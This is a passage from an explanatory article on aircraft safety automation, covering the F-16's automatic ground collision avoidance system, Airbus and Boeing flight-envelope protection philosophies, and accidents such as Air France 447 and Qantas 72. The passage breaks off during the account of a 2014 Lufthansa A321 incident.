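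Engineers had fitted six different warning systems to the F-16 before Auto GCAS, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. A well-timed warning works only if the pilot can hear it, believe it and choose the right manoeuvre. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, an unconscious pilot's chance of responding is zero, and better detection cannot raise it.

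An automatic system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data on accidents involving disorientation. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, found that the data lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or not at all, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The first operational F-16s received Auto GCAS in September 2014.

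### How the aircraft recovers

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, set out the design that NASA and the Air Force were about to test. The system needs no new sensors. It works in this order:

1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. GPS and the aircraft's inertial sensors fix its position on the map.
2. The software scans the map around and ahead of the aircraft, sorts the ground into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. This produces a simple side-on profile of the terrain.
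3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, allowing for a short delay, the roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and the climb that follows. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
4. It keeps comparing this path with the terrain profile. As the margin shrinks, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other, and a warning sounds.
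5. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot then has control again.

A conscious pilot can add to the recovery by pulling harder. The first pilot the system saved, in November 2014, pulled 7 g, and the aircraft recovered about 1,300 feet higher than it would have with the automatic manoeuvre alone.

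Earlier systems used height above the ground as their trigger, which works badly because the height needed for a recovery varies so much. At constant speed, the height lost in a pull-up is

h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, n the pull in multiples of g and γ the dive angle. With a 5 g pull, an aircraft in a 20-degree dive at 300 knots loses about 120 feet. In a 55-degree dive at 652 knots it loses about 3,800 feet. A trigger at 4,000 feet would interrupt every low-level flight, and one at 500 feet would be hopelessly late for the steep dive.

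Auto GCAS decides when to act using "available reaction time", which is how much longer the recovery can be delayed and still clear the ground. This is shorter than the time to impact, so in a steep dive the system may act several thousand feet up, at almost the last moment when recovery is possible.

The F-22 is an exception. Its version keeps the automatic recovery but replaces the terrain scan with a minimum altitude that the pilot sets.

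### Why saving the pilot comes third

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. A fighter's mission includes low-level flying, ground attack, air combat and close formation.

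This order makes sense because pilots need the system so rarely that even a small rate of harmful activations could do more harm than the system prevents. Pilots can also switch it off, and a system that annoyed them would have failed as the six warnings did.

To find out what would annoy pilots, the developers asked them to dive towards terrain under different conditions and start a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Burns reports that the pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds of available reaction time. The team set the automatic recovery to begin when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remained.

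Lyons and colleagues call the interval between the last comfortable moment to pull up and the last possible one the "nuisance budget". A capable pilot who had seen the ground would have pulled up before the system acts, so inaction is good evidence that the pilot is unable to. This largely answers the objection that the pilot may have information the system lacks. TCAS cannot rely on the same evidence because it must issue its instructions early enough for the crew to respond. Pilots can still override the ground collision system for the rare case in which they have deliberately accepted a thinner margin.

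A recovery that starts this late cannot be gentle. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) states formally that the manoeuvre must use the largest command the aircraft allows and that its lowest point must just meet a preset buffer above the terrain. With a softer pull or a larger buffer, the manoeuvre would have to start earlier.

It also leaves little room for error. In the steep dive above, the aircraft descends at about 900 feet per second, or about 225 feet in a quarter of a second. An error of that size in the map, the navigation or the predicted path could use up the whole margin. The system therefore checks its own data continuously, and under the first requirement it should manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse.

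### Flight tests

By 2009 an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995 the ground collision avoidance system saved the test aircraft.

The tests that led to the operational version used a two-seat F-16D. Skoog's plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight, over both smooth ground and mountains. Engineers simulated every run first. Over smooth terrain, the crew had at least four seconds to recover manually on the first runs if the system failed. Later runs reduced this margin to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, but the reductions stopped earlier if the crew reached its limit. Staff in a control room monitored altitude, speed and dive angle and could call off a run. Other flights tested only for nuisance activations, in set manoeuvres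 and in freer flying that resembled real missions.

The programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. If those runs were representative, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.2 per cent. But they were only partly representative, because the pilots were awake, the dives were planned, and engineers presumably had to rely on simulation for the final second or so of margin. The result covers only recoveries that were supposed to happen, and Airman Magazine gives no rate for nuisance activations.

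A US Navy programme manager described the testing problem to Defense Daily as "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

### The save of 5 May 2016

The best-documented case of the system saving a pilot involved a foreign trainee, call sign Ocho, who was flying with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. He passed out while following his instructor's F-16 into a turn of more than 8 g. Most pilots first notice their vision narrowing, and he usually did too, but he told Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that he noticed nothing that day.

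Fighter Sweep gives the altitude and speed at each of the instructor's radio calls. The lowest altitude is from Airman Magazine.

| Event | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| First call to recover | 12,320 | 587 |
| Second call, two seconds later, in a 55-degree dive | 10,800 | 613 |
| Third call, just under two seconds later, as Auto GCAS begins the recovery | 8,760 | 652 |
| Lowest point | Below 4,400 | |

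The pull-up formula gives a lowest point of about 4,950 feet, not allowing for the time spent rolling upright, which fits the record well. Ocho woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled up, but the aircraft had already started its recovery. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, could not tell from his own cockpit whether the trainee or the software had recovered the aircraft, and found out only when they watched the recording from the head-up display.

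### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The research laboratory's page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved in 2022, so the published totals may leave out more recent saves.

To confirm a save, investigators must show from recorded flight data and pilot interviews that the pilot would not have recovered in time without the system. Two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada in 2020, and both regained it during the automatic pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots' own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*).

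The F-22 cases are less clear, and Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three as a save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. That pilot became disoriented in cloud in June 2020 and was upside down at about 600 mph when the system took over. In a 2016 case, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up without further help. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot had not realised how low the aircraft was. Ordinary warning systems could also be credited with saves by that standard, so 12 F-16s and one F-22 is the more reliable total.

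The count of F-16s saved is plausible given earlier accidents. The Air Force averaged 2.6 F-16 ground collisions a year from 1992 to 2004, and about two-thirds of its F-16s later had the system, which suggests about 1.7 saves a year. By July 2020, the system had been credited with saving ten aircraft in just under six years, or 1.7 a year. The calculation ignores changes in flying hours, so the close match is partly luck, but it still makes a large overcount unlikely.

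The research laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground-collision deaths. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design figure based on past accidents, so it is a prediction rather than a result from service.

### Crashes it did not prevent

Most of the known fatal crashes since 2014 involve aircraft that did not yet have the system. Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force was starting to install it. The second pilot saved by Auto GCAS had known them both, and wrote to the developers that earlier installation might have prevented both accidents. In October 2024, a Navy EA-18G hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. That type of aircraft has ground warnings but no automatic recovery.

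An F-16C that crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its pilot, almost certainly lacked Auto GCAS as well. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) gives its serial number as 86-0317. That number belongs to the older jets with analogue flight computers, which the Air Force did not expect to start equipping with the system until 2022.

This accident also points to a weakness that installing Auto GCAS would not remove, which is the system's dependence on reliable position data. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, the aircraft's GPS had degraded shortly after takeoff, and the pilot was trying to realign the navigation system in flight. If the position data is unreliable, the do-no-harm rule may keep Auto GCAS from acting, possibly while the navigation fault is distracting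 the pilot.

Popular Science also mentions a pilot from the Thunderbirds display team who died in 2018 after losing consciousness, but does not specify whether the aircraft had the system. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the research laboratory, believes that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer F-16s. He may be right. The best check would be to compare accident rates per flight hour for F-16s with and without the system.

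### Whether pilots trust it

Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base to learn what had changed their minds. The main reason was that the system did not raise false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons that let them anticipate when it would act, and a recovery that matched the one they had learned in training. The pilots had long experience of the system, and one of the researchers, Skoog, had managed its development, so the sample was likely to be favourable.

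Operational pilots gave a similar account. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots over a year and found that the pilots generally trusted the system about as much as it deserved. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. Thuloweit mentions that a test squadron was checking fixes for problems found in the field.

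Pilots can also trust the system too much. The chevrons show a pilot how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment, and Lyons and colleagues worried that some pilots would use them to fly lower or more aggressively. Ho and colleagues found that the cue could change how pilots fly. Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who directed testing on the F-35, warned in an account from the Air Force Research Laboratory that pilots must not treat the system as a "crutch". If they did, it would sometimes be saving pilots who got into trouble because they were relying on it.

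### The F-35 and the Navy's aircraft

The F-35 began receiving Auto GCAS in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). By 2022 nearly all the Air Force's F-35As had it. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16 in May 2026.

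The Navy and Marine Corps took longer to adopt automatic recovery and are now adding it to their older F/A-18 Hornets as the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS). In *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, Briggs (2026) reports only minor anomalies in 64 test flights, 16 of which were devoted to nuisance activations. Briggs also reports that the fleet rollout is due in 2026. These Hornets have manual throttles, so the software can level the wings and pull up but cannot add power.

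For the newer Super Hornets and Growlers, the Navy admitted in budget documents that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* has since reported that the Navy will install the system.

### Avoiding other aircraft

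The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) applies the same last-moment approach to mid-air collisions, which in fighters happen mostly in training. Pulling up is not always right here, because it could cause the collision. Auto ACAS chooses from nine manoeuvres: seven combinations of roll and pull, a push of the nose below the other aircraft, and one that briefly locks the controls so the pilot cannot steer into danger.

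As with TCAS, the two aircraft need compatible manoeuvres. They continuously exchange data over a radio link to coordinate their escape manoeuvres, but carry them out only if a collision is about to happen. Price says that fighters can manoeuvre very aggressively within 500 feet of each other without triggering the system.

The combined version, Auto ICAS, must also ensure that a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft does not cause a collision with the ground. The research laboratory completed successful flight tests in 2017, but the data link used in them was unsuitable for operational aircraft. The laboratory later said that the only remaining technical gap was the lack of a fast, encrypted replacement. The Pentagon projected that the system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone.

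The United States and Britain were still developing air-to-air collision avoidance for the F-35 in July 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). The system works only between military aircraft, because they share no data link with civil aircraft. It would not have helped in the 2015 collision between an F-16 and a Cessna, which killed both people in the Cessna. Of the three systems, only Auto GCAS has a published service record.

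*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work on an experimental F-16 using control barrier functions, a mathematical technique that changes the pilot's commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

### Why airliners have no equivalent

Airliners have ground-proximity warnings, which have greatly reduced accidents but still depend on the crew to respond. Automatic recovery would add less in an airliner than it does in a fighter, because airline pilots do not fly the 8 g turns that can make a fighter pilot pass out, and there is normally a second pilot who can take over if one is disoriented or ill.

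The manoeuvre is also harder to transfer to airliners. An airliner climbing at an angle of 10 degrees at 250 knots would need about 27 seconds to reach the height of a ridge 2,000 feet above it. The software would have to predict the climb over that whole period, and a small error in weight, wind or thrust could matter. An alert crew would also have had time to respond to a warning. Burns suggested that heavy transports might do better to turn away from high ground than to climb over it, and the Air Force has done basic research on such turns.

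A needless activation would also do more harm in an airliner than in a fighter. Airliners descend towards the ground on every flight, often with people out of their seats, and false sensor readings have misled airliner automation before. These problems don't rule out using the system in airliners. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the time limit pilots find acceptable is the same for all aircraft, because the predicted recovery already accounts for differences in performance.

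Civil aviation has taken automatic intervention furthest for cases where the pilot is incapacitated. Emergency systems on some small aircraft and business jets can choose an airport, talk to air traffic control and land. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that the latest approval covers a single-engine turboprop. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* how widely Garmin's version is now installed. It has had one recorded activation in a real emergency, which was successful. These systems can rescue passengers whose pilot has collapsed, but they do not address the case of an alert, confident crew flying towards a hillside.

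## Flight-envelope protection in airliners

Many airliners have flight-envelope protection, though airliners do not pull up automatically to avoid the ground. The Airbus A320 brought a full set of limits into airline service in 1988, and every airliner Airbus has designed since has them. Pilots cannot exceed these limits when the flight controls are in their normal mode. On Boeing's 777 and 787, however, a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit.

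### From the stick to the elevators

In an older airliner, a mechanical linkage connects the pilot's control column to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The column gets harder to move as the air pushes back on the elevators, but according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, nothing prevents a stall or excessive speed. A fly-by-wire aircraft replaces the linkage with computers that read the pilot's input and send electrical signals to the control surfaces.

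On an Airbus, pulling back the sidestick commands a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g) rather than an elevator angle. The computers move the elevators to produce that load factor, then trim the aircraft to hold its new path when the pilot lets go. Designers can therefore set a limit by capping what the stick can command.

The table shows the main limits in normal law, Airbus's name for the normal mode. The pitch and bank figures are in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the A380, which closely match those for earlier models. The software must let the pilot reach at least the load figures shown, which are from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350.

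| Quantity | Limit | If the pilot releases the stick |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Just short of the stall | Returns to a lower threshold |
| Load factor, flaps in | +2.5 g to −1 g | Returns to 1 g |
| Load factor, flaps out | +2 g to 0 g | Returns to 1 g |
| Bank | 67 degrees either way | Returns to 33 degrees |
| Pitch | 30 degrees up, 15 degrees down | Holds the flight path |
| Speed | Somewhat above the maximum operating speed | Returns below that maximum |

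The bank limit follows from the load limit. In a level turn the load factor is 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle, and it reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees. An aircraft that banked more steeply could not hold its height without exceeding the load limit. According to the FAA, an A350 with the stick fully forward settles at 10 knots below its design dive speed, the highest speed its structure has to withstand.

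Fly-by-wire also removes a warning that the aircraft is losing speed. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as it slows. An Airbus trims itself, so the stick feels the same. The FAA therefore required the A380 to have another way of alerting the crew when it is flying low and slow with too little thrust.

### Pulling fully back

Which limit stops a full pull depends on speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the greatest load the wing can produce is

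n = (V / Vs)²

where V is the speed and Vs the lowest speed at which the wing can support the aircraft in level flight. The wing can produce 2.5 g only above about 1.6 times Vs. If Vs is 130 knots, the angle-of-attack limit applies below about 205 knots and the load limit above it.

When an Airbus is near the stall, the stick commands angle of attack directly, and holding it fully back gives the highest angle the software allows. Another function, alpha floor, applies full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high. To escape from terrain, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and selects full thrust, and the speed brakes retract automatically.

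A pilot in a conventional airliner has to find the best angle of attack by feel, pulling back until the control column starts to shake and then holding the aircraft there. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, with its speed brakes still extended. According to a calculation in the accident report, quoted in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), an aircraft held perfectly at that angle could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact. Rogers, an A320 captain who wrote the paper for the pilots' union ALPA, accepted that fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

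### When the limits disappear

The software needs the aircraft's speed and angle of attack to enforce a limit. The A320 measures each with three sets of sensors, and if one reading differs from the other two, the computers discard it. Airbus (2023) states that the protections survive any single failure but that certain multiple failures can remove some or all of them.

If all three readings differ, the computers cannot determine which is right, and enforcing a limit based on a false reading could force the nose down in normal flight. They therefore switch to alternate law, in which the pilot can stall the aircraft. On the A380, the load limit stays on in this mode. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the stick moves the control surfaces much as it would in a conventional aircraft. Pilots may therefore lose the protection of these limits when instruments are failing and they are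 already busy.

The FAA accepts an aircraft with no stall warning in normal law because the aircraft cannot stall in that mode. The manufacturer must provide a conventional stall warning for any failure of the protection that is not extremely improbable. The FAA applied the same principle to the A321neo XLR in 2024.

Comparing sensors does not help if the wrong readings agree or the checks fail to reject them. False angle-of-attack data made the software lower the nose of a Qantas A330 in 2008 and a Lufthansa A321 in 2014.

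### Boeing's soft limits

Under Boeing's published design philosophy, the pilot has final authority over the aircraft. As a 777 approaches a limit, the control column gets heavier and the crew gets visual and spoken warnings, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall or overstress the aircraft. The pilot can also take direct control by using a guarded switch on the overhead panel to turn off the main flight computers. The A320 has no equivalent single switch.

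The controls may partly explain the difference. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan, which suggested that rising force works poorly as a limit on a small stick with little travel. If so, Airbus may have had little choice once it adopted the sidestick.

### The dispute over the last g

Airliners must withstand 2.5 g in service and 50 per cent more, about 3.8 g, before the structure fails. Rogers argued that a pilot about to hit the ground should be able to use that reserve, since damaging the aircraft is better than crashing it. His example was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g during the dive. The aircraft lost large parts of its tail, but the crew landed it safely in San Francisco.

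According to the pull-up formula in the account of Auto GCAS, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 1,210 feet while pulling up at 2.5 g and about 740 feet at 3.5 g. The 470-foot difference could determine whether it hits the ground. Rogers proposed a button on the stick that would raise the g limit to 3 g when pressed once and 3.5 g when pressed again.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered him in an article by Evans (1999) in *Safety in Avionics*. Lauber said the design was meant to keep aircraft from ever needing more than 2.5 g. In the China Airlines case, the autopilot had tried to hold altitude as the speed fell, whereas an A340 would have given up altitude to keep its speed. An extra half g might also stall the aircraft, and Airbus had no data on which to base training for such a button.

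Rogers argued more broadly that designers cannot foresee everything. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skimmed over the water with too little weight on its wheels for the software to register a landing. The software blocked reverse thrust, the crew could not override it, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. This system was separate from envelope protection, but it also took a decision away from pilots who could see what was happening.

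ALPA then compared the two designs by having its pilots fly escapes from terrain in an A330-200 and a 777-300. They found no clear advantage for the soft limits, and the A330 gave more consistent results and reached the target pull-up more quickly. This finding is more credible because it went against the union's own position. The team still preferred soft limits, but called this a subjective judgement about situations that designers might not have foreseen. The test could not include the surprises that worried them, because the pilots knew what was coming.

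It also found a more immediate problem. Airbus told pilots to pull fully back, but no US airline with its fly-by-wire aircraft was following that procedure because none thought it prudent, so their crews had the restrictions of a hard limit without its main benefit.

Each design worked as its makers intended in the test. The remaining dispute is over how often a pilot needs to exceed a limit and how often a pilot would do so by mistake. Lauber's case is stronger for stalls, because an aircraft gains nothing by going past the angle of greatest lift, while Rogers's is stronger for load, because the structure has reserve strength that the pilot cannot use.

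### How regulators approved hard limits

US airworthiness rules had no standards for software that overrides a pilot, so the FAA issued special conditions, which are extra rules for one aircraft type with an unusual feature. These require a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, so Airbus did not have to prove that hard limits were safer than soft ones.

The conditions mostly protect the pilot's room to manoeuvre. The load limit must be at least 2.5 g with the flaps in, the bank limit must allow enough bank for emergencies, and a failure of the protection must not create a hazard. In 2009, EASA proposed the same 2.5 g minimum for the A350 with the flaps in, and 2 g with them out. It also wanted Airbus to clarify when the other protections could further reduce the available load.

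The FAA acknowledged in 2006 that some pilots were used to having spare load capacity for extreme emergencies. It cited research by Airbus, which had an obvious interest in the result. The research found that pilots rarely if ever used this capacity to avoid collisions, and that other Airbus protections would have prevented most or all of the recorded upsets in which pilots had exceeded the load limit. By 2014 the FAA saw "no regulatory or safety reason" to block load limiting, and suggested that pilots might use the stick's full range more freely if they knew the structure was safe.

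Only Boeing commented on the A380 conditions, and it asked for changes to details without opposing hard limits. Nobody commented on the conditions for the A350 load limit.

Because the A380's software resists a dive at high speed, Airbus proposed a smaller margin between the design cruising speed and the design dive speed. The smaller margin makes the aircraft depend more on the software, so the FAA capped how often it may fail. Boeing complained that the cap allowed one failure in 1,000 flight hours, while similar functions on the 777 were allowed only one in 100,000. The FAA replied that the overall protection was essentially the same because the A380 alerts the crew to a failure and gives them a procedure to follow.

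An approved limit can still have flaws. In 2019 the FAA issued a directive for two A320neo models after analysis and laboratory tests showed that certain manoeuvres could weaken the angle-of-attack protection and let the nose rise too far.

Regulators have not chosen between the two philosophies. A US safety programme summarised in SKYbrary's *SE040* asked manufacturers to build protection against low speed and excessive bank into new designs, with either "hard or soft limits".

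### Habsheim, 1988

The first fatal A320 accident happened about three months after the type entered service. On 26 June 1988 an Air France crew with 130 passengers made a slow, low pass over an air show at Habsheim in eastern France. They had planned to fly at 100 feet but descended to about 30 feet with the engines idling. They applied full power too late to clear the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died.

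The official inquiry blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly and for adding power too late. It found that the engines had responded as certified. The captain, Michel Asseline, maintained that the engines had responded slowly and that the aircraft had not raised its nose when he pulled back. His supporters also alleged that somebody had tampered with the flight recorders. A French court convicted Asseline of manslaughter in 1997.

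Asseline's complaint about the nose is plausible, since the software is designed to limit how far a pilot can raise the nose at very low speed. But the aircraft had almost no spare energy, and a higher nose would have added drag and brought it closer to a stall. Alpha floor could have added thrust earlier, but Asseline had planned to disable it for the display. The protection probably kept the aircraft from stalling into the trees, but it could not make up for the lack of thrust and height.

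### The Hudson ditching, 2009

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, partly credited the aircraft's flight-envelope protections for the outcome.

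The aircraft stayed in normal law and kept its flight-envelope protections only because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, soon after the bird strike. Starting the unit was on the crew's checklist, but they never reached that item.

He meant to keep a safe margin above stall speed, but under stress he let the speed fall. In the last 200 feet he was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed a crew should normally select. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water, and in the last 50 feet he pulled the stick fully back. The NTSB concluded that the software let him pull fully back without risking a stall.

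The protection also held the nose lower than the pilot was asking for. Built-in features weakened his input, although the angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the maximum of 17.5 for that weight and flap setting. The FAA wrote more bluntly in *Airbus SAS A320-214* that the protection "inhibited the flare", the final raising of the nose that softens a landing. The NTSB nevertheless wrote that the aircraft had given its maximum performance. That is hard to reconcile with the unused margin, unless the NTSB meant the most the software would allow.

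The hard touchdown damaged the fuselage, but the NTSB traced it mainly to the low speed and the difficulty of ditching without engines. The NTSB recommended teaching pilots that the protection can weaken their inputs, which Airbus's training had not covered, but it did not ask Airbus to change the software.

Nobody can know whether the captain would have stalled a conventional aircraft. Its control column would have shaken to warn him. The A320 has no such cue, and repeated ground-proximity alerts had probably suppressed its spoken low-speed warning. The ditching is good evidence that the protection works as designed when a capable pilot is overloaded, but weaker evidence that it saved the aircraft.

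### Air France 447, 2009

Less than five months later, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which removed the stall limit.

According to the French investigators, the pilot flying pulled the nose up and climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the pilot kept pulling the nose up for most of the descent. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

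The warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

In normal law, the same pull would not have stalled the aircraft. The crash therefore supports the case for the protection while it works, but also shows the danger of relying on it. Airbus pilots learn that a full pull is safe, which is not true in alternate law. An AirAsia A320 crashed in December 2014 after its crew also lost the protections and stalled. The 777 loses its protections in its backup modes too, so the problem is not limited to aircraft with hard limits. It is a form of the skill loss that Bainbridge warned about, and simulator training in stalls without the protections can address it.

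### Accident rates by aircraft generation

The broadest evidence comes from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts jets into four generations. The third has electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth adds fly-by-wire control with envelope protection. Over the whole record, the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower than the third's.

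In the ten years to 2025, fourth-generation airliners had no such accidents, while the third generation had about 0.06 per million flights. The fourth generation made more than 100 million flights in that decade, and at the third generation's rate, 100 million flights would have produced about six accidents. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the zero depends on the period chosen, because the Air France 447 and AirAsia crashes both happened before it began.

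The cause of the difference is much less certain. Newer aircraft tend to fly for airlines with more money, better training and stricter regulators, and Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with a notable part of the long-term improvement. The categories are also imperfect, since the third generation includes the 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its software acted on false sensor data. The figures exclude the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

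Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway, offer a rough check on the benefit of envelope protection. Limits on bank and angle of attack do little to prevent them, yet their fatal rate is also 60 per cent lower in the fourth generation. If that reduction reflects all the other improvements in newer aircraft and their operators, those improvements alone would have cut loss-of-control accidents to 40 per cent of the older rate. The rate actually fell to 9 per cent, so protection would have removed about three-quarters of the remainder. This is only an illustration, since Airbus attributes part of the runway improvement to fly-by-wire and energy management, but it suggests that the benefit is large even if 91 per cent overstates it.

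None of this shows that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus puts the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in the same generation as its own hard-limit aircraft. The two designs give different results only when a pilot keeps pulling past the limit, and accidents in which this difference matters are too rare to compare. Flight recorder data from the 777 and 787 could show how often crews exceed a soft limit and whether they needed to.

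## Accidents and incidents in which the automation was wrong

Loss of control is less common in airliners with flight-envelope protection than in older types, but on some flights the automation created the danger. In 2008 and 2014, false sensor readings caused the software of two Airbus aircraft to push the nose down while the pilots pulled back. Nobody died in either incident. In 2018 and 2019, a different kind of software pushed the nose down on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and 346 people died. TCAS can also be wrong, and the rules may then require a pilot to avoid an aircraft that is not there.

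### Qantas 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of the three units that supply the flight computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected. The crew received both stall and overspeed warnings, although nothing else suggested that the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast. No message indicated a fault in the flight controls.

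Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the computers' command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 people, 12 seriously. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the ATSB found that the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft fell 690 feet before it began to return to its cruising height. Less than three minutes after the first drop, the computers lowered the nose again, less severely, and again did not respond to the captain at first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

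The computers had a check against false readings. They normally averaged the angle-of-attack values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed clearly from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked for almost any single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the stored value expired. The faulty unit had probably labelled the value of another quantity as angle of attack.

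The ATSB knew of only three cases of this fault in 128 million hours of the unit's operation. Only this one had made an A330 or A340 pitch down, in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification guidance allows up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" effect, the class below "catastrophic", and the ATSB judged that the flaw had met the standard. However, a rate based on one event is very uncertain, and peer review, a safety assessment and testing had all missed the flaw in the early 1990s. Airbus has since redesigned the check.

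The captain had already stopped relying on his own display and was flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. These gave him better information than the automation was using, but he could not act on it for two seconds.

### The A321 near Bilbao, 2014

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain. As it passed 19,500 feet, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The BFU's interim report (2015) describes what happened next.

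The frozen readings were harmless at first because they were below the angle at which the protection activates. But that threshold falls as an aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, and it was down to 4.2 degrees as the aircraft neared 31,000 feet. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection activated and lowered the nose to reduce an angle of attack that was not too high. The command continued because the frozen readings could not fall as the nose dropped, and because the dive increased the aircraft's speed, which lowered the threshold further.

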